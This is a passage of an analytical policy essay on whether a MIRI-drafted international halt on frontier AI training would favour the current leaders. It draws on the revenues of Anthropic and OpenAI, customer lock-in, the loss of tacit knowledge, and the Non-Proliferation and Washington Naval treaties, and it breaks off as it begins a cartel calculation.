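A short halt would leave the United States well ahead in chips whatever the rules on production, because China cannot expand its output fast enough. Over ten years, the American lead is much less certain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the decisive period for AI in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers will still be behind. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforced its controls well. If the decisive period came then, it thinks China would be in a strong position. Astral Codex Ten reports that China itself expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. A halt until the mid-2030s might therefore delay the contest past America's strongest years, to a time when China is much stronger.

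China's main weakness is a shortage of compute. A Freedom Frequency writer used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it ever solved that problem. It has more electricity and more researchers, and it coordinates the use of AI across its economy better. A halt on training would give it time to build chip plants without falling further behind in models.

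The leaders' advantage could also grow during a halt. CNAS (2025) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the country with the most compute trains the best systems, deploys them widely and runs the experiments that lead to further progress. A halt would stop the training and most of the experiments, but wide deployment could still help American companies earn more, design better chips and build more data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A halt limited to training would still allow them to build that infrastructure.

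Epoch estimates that China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions. A long halt would allow more time for one to happen. A war over Taiwan would be the worst case for both countries.

The length of the halt matters most if chip production is unrestricted and China's output grows much faster than it does now. In the example where China's stock keeps doubling, the United States would still have five times China's compute after two years, but only half as much as China after ten.

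## Whether customers, data and skilled staff would stay with the leaders

Owning chips during a halt is profitable only if customers keep buying the AI services that run on them. In this section, "leaders" means OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling AI, and "followers" means companies with weaker models, except where a passage names countries. Google's models are also near the frontier, but Google can fall back on its advertising business.

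### What the leaders earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's, because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives the third-quarter results from an amended version, though auditors normally check only the full-year figures in such a filing. OpenAI's accounts are private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for the company's revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats a press report of its operating loss, also from an unnamed source.

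More recent figures are for annualised revenue, roughly current sales projected over a year. Anthropic's is an outside estimate by the research firm Sacra (2026). OpenAI's comes from unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | Company filing, probably unaudited |
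| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, annualised, end of October | $80 billion | | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of November | $50 billion | | Unnamed sources |

The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Their customers also differ. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue.

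Followers earn far less than the leaders. 80,000 Hours estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earned a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. If that ratio still held in the third quarter, the six companies' revenue would have been about $2.7 billion, or $450 million each on average.

But Anthropic was recently a follower. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Much of the rise came from its programming tool, Claude Code, which became more useful as the models behind it improved. A halt would prevent the next company from catching up this way.

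### Why customers might stay

Long contracts would be the simplest way to keep customers, but most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long contracts and reports that some have already cut their use because of the cost.

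Existing customers have been spending much more on Claude. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after counting those who cut back or left. But customers who pay by use can cut their spending as quickly as they raised it. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and such a client presumably spends less the next month.

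Integration into customers' own systems is probably a stronger tie. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note for investors, estimates that Claude Code has 54 per cent of the business market for AI programming tools. Customers have built it into their automated systems for testing and releasing software, and into their regulatory compliance procedures. PitchBook reckons that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching does not fade in the same way. Open-weight models come without the integration and support that large customers pay for. If this is right, a halt would leave the leaders with the more durable of their two advantages, the cost to customers of switching.

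Other evidence suggests that customers are less tied to their suppliers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes lists deep integration among the things Anthropic has yet to achieve. In a survey of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47 per cent thought their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). But losing a supplier overnight is much worse than replacing one over six months. When Anthropic switched off its top models for a time in the summer of 2026, teams that had planned for a model to disappear barely noticed, according to Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra. A ten-year halt would give every customer time to make such plans.

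The leaders also share their customers with the companies that rent them computers. In the first nine months of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers, chiefly Amazon and Google. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that cloud providers could favour their own AI models in price or placement. If models became more alike during a halt, a cloud provider would lose less by favouring its own.

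The leaders' cash might protect them better than the loyalty of customers and staff, because they could buy rivals that ran short of money. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

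However, the leaders have also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Financial Express puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* counts at least $417 billion in firm commitments, or about six years of revenue. The difference between the two figures is probably contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Both companies expected revenue to keep growing fast when they made these commitments. If a halt ended that growth, much of the cash they might have used to buy rivals would go to suppliers, unless the suppliers agreed to renegotiate. A follower with few commitments might come through a halt more safely than a leader.

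### Why prices might fall towards running cost

If models stopped improving, sellers would have less to compete on besides price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job costs $2 to run on either the leader's model or the follower's, and that the leader's better answer is worth an extra $3 to the buyer. If the follower sells at cost, the leader can charge almost $5. Once the follower's model is as good, each can win the buyer by charging slightly less than the other, and the price falls towards $2. The price also falls this way if the follower's model stays weaker but the buyer finds its answer good enough.

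The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast. TechCentral.ie reports Morningstar's calculation that processing the same amount of text at the same quality cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now, a drop of 97 per cent, or roughly sevenfold each year.

Prices at the frontier have fallen less evenly. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 per cent in July, while Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20 per cent in September. Today a leader can let the price of last year's quality collapse because it has something better to sell. During a halt, today's best quality would age without anything better replacing it. Whether its price also collapsed would depend on how many companies could match that quality, which would depend on the training cap.

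Costs would probably also fall more slowly than before. Part of the earlier fall came from training methods that let a small model do what once required a large one, and the MIRI draft would restrict research into such methods. Better chips and cheaper ways to run finished models could still lower costs where the rules allowed them.

Software developers already commonly switch between AI models on price. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. These figures mean that Vercel's customers paid at least 1.8 times as much for a given amount of text from Claude as from an open model, and probably much more. They moved bulk work to cheap models and kept paying for the stronger one where they thought it mattered. A leader can therefore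 lose most of the volume and still keep most of the spending. Vercel's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so a bank or hospital would probably move more slowly.

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers may be paying for novelty, in which case they would spend less without it. But they may have moved from an older Claude model because the new one was better and switching was easy, in which case they would probably keep using the model they had if no successor came.

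OpenAI's annualised revenue surged after GPT-6 came out in September, then stayed at around $50 billion through October and November, largely because GPT-6.2 did not impress customers. Revenue did not fall, even though rivals were releasing better models at the time. Mowshowitz similarly attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. During a halt, nobody could take customers away with a better new model, so a leader's revenue might hold up better than it does after a weak release today. Price would then be the main reason for customers to leave.

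Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models is "existential and, frankly, escalating". Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's figures in TechCentral.ie, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If a halt preserved this gap, buyers would have to decide, task by task, whether four months of progress was worth twice the price. Larridin found that a Chinese model could handle about three-quarters of engineering tasks, which suggests that the extra progress often would not be worth the higher price.

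Lower prices do not necessarily reduce revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. But much of that growth comes from better models, which can do work that earlier ones could not. If models stopped improving, usage would still spread to companies that have not yet adopted AI, but its growth would probably slow sooner.

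Anthropic has little room to cut prices unless usage grows. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 per cent of its revenue. If it had sold the same amount at half the price, its revenue would not have covered that spending. A halt would reduce its spending on training, though contracts commit it to much of its compute whether or not it uses it.

### What usage data would be worth

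A company with more users sees more of what its product gets wrong. It can learn which instructions confuse the model, which documents the model should look up, and when a cheaper model would do. It can use these lessons to improve the product without a larger model, and the MIRI draft would allow most of these improvements. OpenAI, with over a billion weekly users, would learn of rare problems long before a follower with a few million.

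The draft's limit on further training would let a model with 100 billion active weights train on only about 33 million long answers. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users received one such answer a week, OpenAI would collect 35 times that many every week. It could pick the best examples from a much larger collection than a follower has, but it couldn't train on more of them. A looser limit would make a large collection more valuable.

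Competitors can also obtain usage data. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi harvested its customers' coding sessions, and that Alibaba's campaign to collect 151 million exchanges with Claude concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Customers also keep much of the data themselves. A firm that has used Claude to write code for two years has the code, the tests and usually the instructions, and could give them all to its next supplier.

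Usage data would therefore give the leaders a limited advantage, mainly in finding faults in their products. This advantage would be strongest in consumer services. ChatGPT's advertising business, which recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, depends more on how many people use the service than on whether its model is the best.

### What researchers would do

Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous year. Karpf has seen it advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, while its competitors attract top engineers with eight- or nine-figure salaries. Companies pay so much because a few people may determine whether the next model leads. If the law forbade the next model, companies would have little reason to keep paying such high salaries.

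A leader might still pay to keep its researchers together until training resumed. Even at an average of $1 million each, an invented figure, Anthropic's staff would cost $5.3 billion a year, about 8 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Few followers could match that spending. The leaders could also give staff work the halt allows, such as safety research or making finished models cheaper to run.

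Many skilled staff would probably leave the leaders anyway. People who joined to build the most capable models might find ten years of maintenance dull, and those who hold shares in Anthropic will eventually be able to sell them on the stock market. Some would go to medicine, robotics or universities, which would not help followers. Others would join or start competitors, as they do now. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. California, where both leaders are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from working for a rival. Under a halt, a former OpenAI engineer could not help a follower train a larger model, but could show it how to run its models more cheaply and get more out of a small training run.

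Know-how can also disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the historical record and interviews with weapons designers to study how this might happen. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully write down. Spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed account of the American bomb, and British scientists had helped to build it. Yet the Soviet Union took about four years from the start of its full-scale programme to its first test, and Britain took more than five, compared with about three for the original project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a newcomer partly has to reinvent such a weapon rather than simply copy it.

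Nuclear weapons designers told Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that judgement came from years of work alongside experienced colleagues and from seeing how tests turned out. The two researchers argued that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". They thought even a ban on testing could erode the knowledge.

Training a frontier model also takes judgement. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months and decide what to do when a run goes wrong. Anthropic warns investors that no run is certain to succeed. Under a low training cap, nobody could practise these skills. The MIRI draft would go further than a test ban by also banning the teaching of prohibited research.

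But AI developers have much more of their knowledge in writing than weapons designers did, including code, records of past training runs and thousands of published papers. They could keep practising on small runs, and existing models could explain the old code to new staff. The skills most likely to fade are those that can be learned only from very large runs, which are also the skills in which the leaders are furthest ahead.

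The longer a halt lasted, the less know-how would remain. If a fifth of a leader's researchers left each year, about half would be gone after three years and nearly nine-tenths after ten. In the first few years, their departure would spread knowledge to followers. Later, the leaders' advantage in experience would shrink because fewer people anywhere would remember how to do a large training run. Governments can slow this loss. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, it paid its laboratories to keep designers at work on simulations and other experiments, and a government that expected a halt to end might do the same for AI.

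### What belongs to companies and what to governments

Customers, cash and usage data can move between American companies without affecting America's overall position. ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American developers lost in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese developers, and the same is probably true of a halt. When an American firm replaces Claude with a Chinese open-weight model, it often runs that model on an American cloud provider's chips. Anthropic then loses revenue to the cloud provider, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing.

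An American leader keeps its foreign customers only as long as its government allows. In the summer, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its top models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone because that was the only way to comply in time. Each such order gives foreign customers another reason to look for a supplier elsewhere, and in a halt they could turn to other companies' existing models or an open-weight one.

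Skilled staff can change employers, but governments can restrict their movement between countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A halt might lead governments to loosen such restrictions, since researchers who could not build better models would be less valuable to a rival, or to tighten them if either government feared that the other was preparing to restart. In either case, know-how would spread more easily within the United States than to China, so skilled staff would do more to protect the American lead than the lead of any one American company.

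## Who writes the rules, and which rules favour those ahead

During a halt, customers could switch suppliers and researchers could switch employers, but a country that disliked the rules could not change them on its own. In this section, "leaders" means the United States and China, which would draft any workable agreement, and "followers" means all other states, except where a passage compares the two leaders.

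The founders of a regime make several choices that later members have to accept. They set the date that separates what already exists from what is new, the level of the cap, and the unit used to measure it. They also decide what is exempt, who may revise the rules, and what has to happen before the rules lapse. Each choice can make sense on safety grounds and still favour the founders.

The start date of a halt can favour the developers with the most computing power. If negotiators announce that a halt will begin in a year, every developer has a year to finish one last model. In that time, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could complete seven training runs, each of which would take China's Horinger data centre almost two years. A cut-off date in the past prevents this rush, but the negotiators then have to choose whose recent work to leave out.

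A treaty's founders don't get everything they want, because they need other countries to sign. Two earlier treaties show that they concede more to countries whose signatures they need more.

### The nuclear cut-off date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes by date. Under Article IX, according to the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 18 months after that date, so no country could qualify by rushing to test. The five countries that qualified were the United States and the Soviet Union, which had led the drafting, and Britain, France and China. China had first tested a bomb in October 1964.

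Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and received promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would provide nuclear devices for digging canals and harbours, an idea that was fashionable at the time, as cheaply as possible and without charging for research and development. Interest in the idea faded and the clause went unused.

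India was closer to a bomb than most of the countries that missed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) records list India among the abstainers, along with Brazil, Argentina and France. India has never joined, and its governments have long called the treaty discriminatory because it lets some states keep weapons that it forbids to others. India exploded a device in May 1974, less than ten years after China's first test. If it had done so before 1967, it would have had the same legal status as China under the treaty.

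After 58 years, the Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the original five states as nuclear powers, and any of them can block an amendment to the cutoff date that defines the group. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Because India stayed out, most suppliers refused it civil nuclear trade for decades, until they made an exception for it in 2008. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. It probably deserves some of that credit, though many of its members never tried to build a bomb.

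The promises to the other members were harder to enforce than the ban. Critics complain of slow progress towards the disarmament promised in Article VI, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia article *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The negotiators had set no deadline or numerical targets for it. Members without nuclear weapons had one good opportunity to press for more, because Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, giving up the threat of letting it lapse.

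An AI halt would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it would stop the leaders' own development. The NPT left the five recognised nuclear powers free to build better weapons, so the gap could widen. Other countries can also use leading AI models, since an Indian company can buy access to Claude or download Kimi, whereas a country without a bomb can't rent one. But countries don't make money from their nuclear weapons, while the leaders in a halt could sell their exempt models to the countries they had barred from matching them. An AI cut-off would also be more arbitrary, because a country either has or has not exploded a bomb, but models improve by degrees, and much would depend on where the drafters drew the line.

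### Five, five and three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on the signatories' capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the first three powers is 5:5:3. The treaty named the ships each power could keep, initially including 18 American, 22 British and ten Japanese. The three biggest navies had to dispose of the rest, and apart from agreed exceptions no signatory could begin a new capital ship for ten years.

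Even the treaty's unit for measuring ships, "standard displacement", favoured the Americans and the British over the Japanese. It left out the weight of fuel, which suited navies whose ships had to cross oceans, while the Japanese expected to fight closer to home.

The exceptions came from bargaining over ships that were new or nearly finished. Japan wanted to keep the battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had proposed to scrap. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan kept it by scrapping more of its older ships. In exchange, the United States completed two battleships that were over 90 per cent finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, was allowed to build two new ones. France had asked for 350,000 tons and settled for half after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines.

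Japan also gained from Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without stronger American bases nearby, a smaller Japanese fleet could still hope to control its own waters.

Without the treaty, Japan would have faced a shipbuilding race that it would probably have lost. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, said that Japan lacked the power for a naval race with America. He called the treaty's ratio "a treaty to restrict the other parties", according to exl.pages.dev's *Washington Naval Treaty*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. If he was right, the treaty left Japan in a stronger position relative to its rivals than open competition would have. A Chinese official could reason the same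 way about AI, and prefer a halt with China seven months behind to a race against a country with nine times its compute.

The ratio lasted a little over 13 years after ratification. Under Article XXIII, the treaty ran until the end of 1936, and a power that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice (copy at the National Library of New Zealand). Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, two days before the deadline. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

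A month earlier, Saito had proposed a common upper limit for all navies (Press Association, *No Ratios*). He told the Americans that Japan would discard half its navy to get one (Press Association, *Japan to Act*). A common limit would have favoured Japan, which needed a fleet for one ocean while its rivals needed fleets for several. Japan may also have expected a refusal, in which case the offer carried little risk. Still, Japan had once accepted a lower rank and now said it would rather have fewer ships than be ranked below anyone. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted Japan's decision not to renew the treaty but accepted that any nation may make that choice. In 1937 Japan began the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons.

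The biggest difference between the naval precedent and the MIRI draft is that the naval leaders gave up ships, while the AI leaders would keep every model they had. Ships also take years to build and, unlike AI models, cannot be copied overnight. All five naval powers negotiated their own places in the ranking, while countries such as India and France might have to join an AI agreement that others had already written.

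### Three sets of rules

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to prevent superintelligence, not to protect anyone's position, but several of its clauses would affect who is ahead. The table compares those clauses with the two treaties. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their draft best guesses that need further study.

| | Nuclear treaty | Naval treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives a country the higher rank | A test before 1 January 1967 | A tonnage quota and a list of ships | Having strong models when the agreement takes effect |
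| What the leaders give up | No weapons by any set date | Ships, building programmes and some Pacific bases | Further frontier training |
| Who can change the rules | A majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA's board members | The five powers by agreement | The United States and China by agreement, unless they admit others to the council |
| Notice to leave | Three months | Two years, with the end of 1936 as the earliest exit | Twelve months, with the loss of large chip clusters |
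| Duration | Indefinite since 1995 | To the end of 1936, or longer if nobody gave notice | Unlimited |

### Existing models

The MIRI draft sets a common upper limit on new training, close to what Saito asked for. By itself, the limit would help followers, because many governments and companies could afford a training run of that size and the leaders could not use their extra chips to train anything larger. But the draft also exempts existing models, which restores the leaders' advantage because followers might need years to match the largest of those models.

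The exemption covers everything trained before the agreement enters into force, which could be long after the signing. Negotiators could prevent a last-minute rush by choosing an earlier date, as the nuclear powers did. The naval treaty counted its ten-year building ban from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. An AI agreement could similarly exempt only models that existed when talks began. Customers who had started using a newer model would then lose it, and developers could still start rushing as soon as they heard rumours of talks.

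A more thorough remedy is to limit the existing models too. The strictest version would ban the use of any model trained above the cap, much as the naval powers scrapped ships. The world would lose the best AI it has, and companies like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from its newest models, would fight the treaty. Nobody could fully enforce the ban, because people have already downloaded open-weight models such as Kimi, and criminals could keep running them after hospitals had given up Claude.

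Governments might instead limit how much the leaders could use their largest models, or for what. Safety could require such limits anyway. Scher and colleagues would extend the rules to the use of any model that could substantially automate AI research. If the leaders' best models can already do this, restricting their use would also narrow the gap. But monitoring use is harder than monitoring training, and would intrude more on everyone's privacy.

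### Guaranteed access

Followers could also accept the exemption if the leaders had to share its benefits. Leaders would sell every member access to their exempt models at a price that covered running costs but not past research, following the pricing rule in Article V of the NPT, which has never been used. Taxing the owner's windfall profits would also share the money, but would not by itself guarantee members access to the models.

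Negotiators would have to write this promise more precisely than Article IV of the NPT, which sets no quantity, price or date for its "fullest possible exchange". A useful clause would state how much capacity each member could buy and how much notice a supplier had to give before ending a service. It would also have to bind the leaders' governments, which can order a supplier to cut off foreign users, as Washington did in 2026. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily give up the power to cut off a country it considered hostile.

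Guaranteed access would take away most of the leaders' profit from their exempt models, and with it some of their reason to keep improving the service. It would also give strong models to more people who might misuse them. Followers would still depend on a foreign supplier, which is Mensch's objection to building on other companies' models. Limiting access to members, on the other hand, would give other countries a reason to join. Scher and colleagues mention that an agreement could go further than their draft and ban outsiders from renting members' chips or using members' models remotely.

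### Changing the limits

Under the draft, amendments take effect when the executive council agrees on them. MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Other countries can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council does not have to adopt their recommendations.

The head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits for up to 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Such changes would nearly always lower the limits, since it is hard to imagine an emergency that requires larger training runs. Each reduction would leave followers further behind the exempt models. If the cap fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, an exempt model trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP would have used 5,000 times as much compute as the largest lawful new model, up from 500 times.

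Negotiators could require limits on the use of the largest existing models to tighten whenever the cap fell. The leaders would then have a reason not to lower the cap unless the danger was real, but they would also hesitate when it was, because every cut would take services away from their own customers.

An earlier version of the same proposal was more favourable to followers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, lets a conference of all members set overall policy. A developer that reports a medium-sized training run may go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time. The agency keeps information about the run confidential unless it finds a breach. In the later draft, a run of that size cannot start without American and Chinese approval, and the technical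 body shares information about it with both governments.

A French developer would therefore have to wait for permission from the governments of its strongest competitors, and those governments could learn about its plans. Restoring the 30-day deadline and the confidentiality rule would remove much of this advantage. But a dangerous run might then start because an official was slow, and Washington and Beijing would have less information with which to check each other.

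The United States or China could also delay a rival's medical or self-driving product by vetoing any exemption for a larger training run. Published criteria for exemptions would make that harder, but would also show developers how to present a general-purpose model as a medical one.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The draft's rules are looser for AI chips than for chipmaking equipment. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but the council would have to approve each sale of the machines that make them, after judging the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the agreement. The reason Scher and colleagues give is that chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country for much longer, and a state might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

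The rule on chips would be better for China than the present American controls, though it would not oblige American companies to sell or Washington to let them. The rule on equipment could be worse. The United States could refuse China advanced lithography machines for as long as the agreement lasted, and China could do the same to India. The draft also restricts advances in chip manufacturing, and it is unclear whether it would count as an advance if a Chinese company reproduced a machine ASML already sells. If the technical body decided that it did, China would have to stop trying to catch up in chips as well as in models.

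Sharing computing power would compensate followers without spreading chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could pool resources at an early stage of cooperation, so that each would not need its own full programme. If the United States put 1 per cent of its chips, about 250,000 H100-equivalents, into a pool for followers, the pool would be more than 200 times larger than the Indian government's programme, which amounts to about 1,060 chips running for a year. The pooled chips would cost about $8 billion at 2025 prices.

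That is a small sum compared with the leading companies' spending, but demand for chips exceeds supply, and the pool would take capacity from paying customers. Followers would also depend on the country that hosted it. Placing the chips in the followers' own countries would avoid this dependence, but the leaders would worry that someone might seize the chips for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues mention that leaders could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The pool could be hosted in those countries too. American and Chinese companies would probably resist, and their governments might not trust any host enough.

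### Leaving the agreement

The draft would make leaving far harder than either treaty did. A country would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above the threshold. If it then worked towards superintelligence, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack. Scher and colleagues want high barriers because one departure could restart the race. They point to North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

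If a follower came to resent its place and gave notice to leave, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, it would therefore lose its AI data centres. Its threat to leave would carry little weight, so other members would have less reason to listen to its complaints. The leaders, the United States and China, could still use that threat to get their way, because nobody could easily make either surrender its chips.

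A gentler exit rule would let a departing country keep its chips under outside supervision and use them only to run existing models. This would restore some of the followers' bargaining power. But it would also help a government that planned to leave, wait until attention moved elsewhere, and then expel the supervisors.

### Ending the halt

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods for making superintelligence safe. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. They say world leaders might add other conditions, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. They think the halt could last decades.

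Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt going alone. The United States could restart fastest, so it might want to end the halt early, while China might prefer to wait until its chip factories had caught up. Followers could neither end nor prolong the halt. The proposed worldwide project could matter a great deal to them, because a company's old lead would count for much less if the project were the only lawful developer of stronger models. The draft does not settle who would run the project or share its results.

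An expiry date would stop the leaders from keeping a favourable arrangement indefinitely. Japan could lawfully leave the Washington Naval Treaty's warship ratio at the end of 1936, and the other powers had two years' warning. But countries would know the date in advance and would spend the last years of a halt accumulating chips for the restart. The halt could also expire before anyone knew how to make stronger AI safe. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be long enough.

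Negotiators could avoid part of this drawback by putting the expiry date only on the clauses that favour the leaders and leaving the training ban in force. The exemption for the largest models and the veto on chipmaking equipment could lapse after ten years unless all members renewed them. This would give followers the kind of bargaining power that the NPT's members gave up in 1995. But if one member blocked renewal, people around the world would lose models that had become part of their work, and more countries would be able to build the chip factories that the halt was meant to control.

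## Whether the halting states would be collecting a cartel's profits

The founders of a treaty can give themselves a privileged place in it without making any money from it. Calling a halt a cartel is the narrower accusation that its members would hold back together because doing so is profitable. In this section, "leaders" means the companies with the strongest models, and countries are referred to by name.

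### How a cartel earns its money

A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to restrict what they supply or develop so that each earns more. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, and buyers would take 80 units at that price and ten fewer for every extra dollar. Competition pushes the price down to $2. If the sellers agree to charge $6 instead, they sell 40 units and share $160 of rent, meaning income above what competition would allow. Buyers also lose $80 of net benefit from the 40 units they no longer buy, which the sellers don't receive.

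Such agreements are hard to keep. A seller who secretly charges $5.90 could take every customer and earn nearly the whole $160 alone. A cartel therefore has to catch members who undercut it and keep new sellers out.

An agreement to stop improving products is different because competition can still set the price. Members save what they would have spent on research, and none loses customers to a rival's better version. Buyers never see the product they would otherwise have had, so their loss is hard to estimate.

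Whether an agreement to stop research is profitable depends on what the research would achieve. The group loses nothing by stopping research that only moves customers from one rival to another, but it gives up sales by stopping research that would create new uses. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an established seller gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces one the seller already offers. Companies therefore gain most from stopping together when the research threatens products that earn them large profits.

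A joint halt raises a company's yearly profit when

R + M > G

where R is the research spending it saves, M is the change in what it earns on existing products, and G is the profit it would have made from better ones. M can be negative, because prices would fall towards running cost if the rules let followers match the leaders' models.

### The sum for Anthropic

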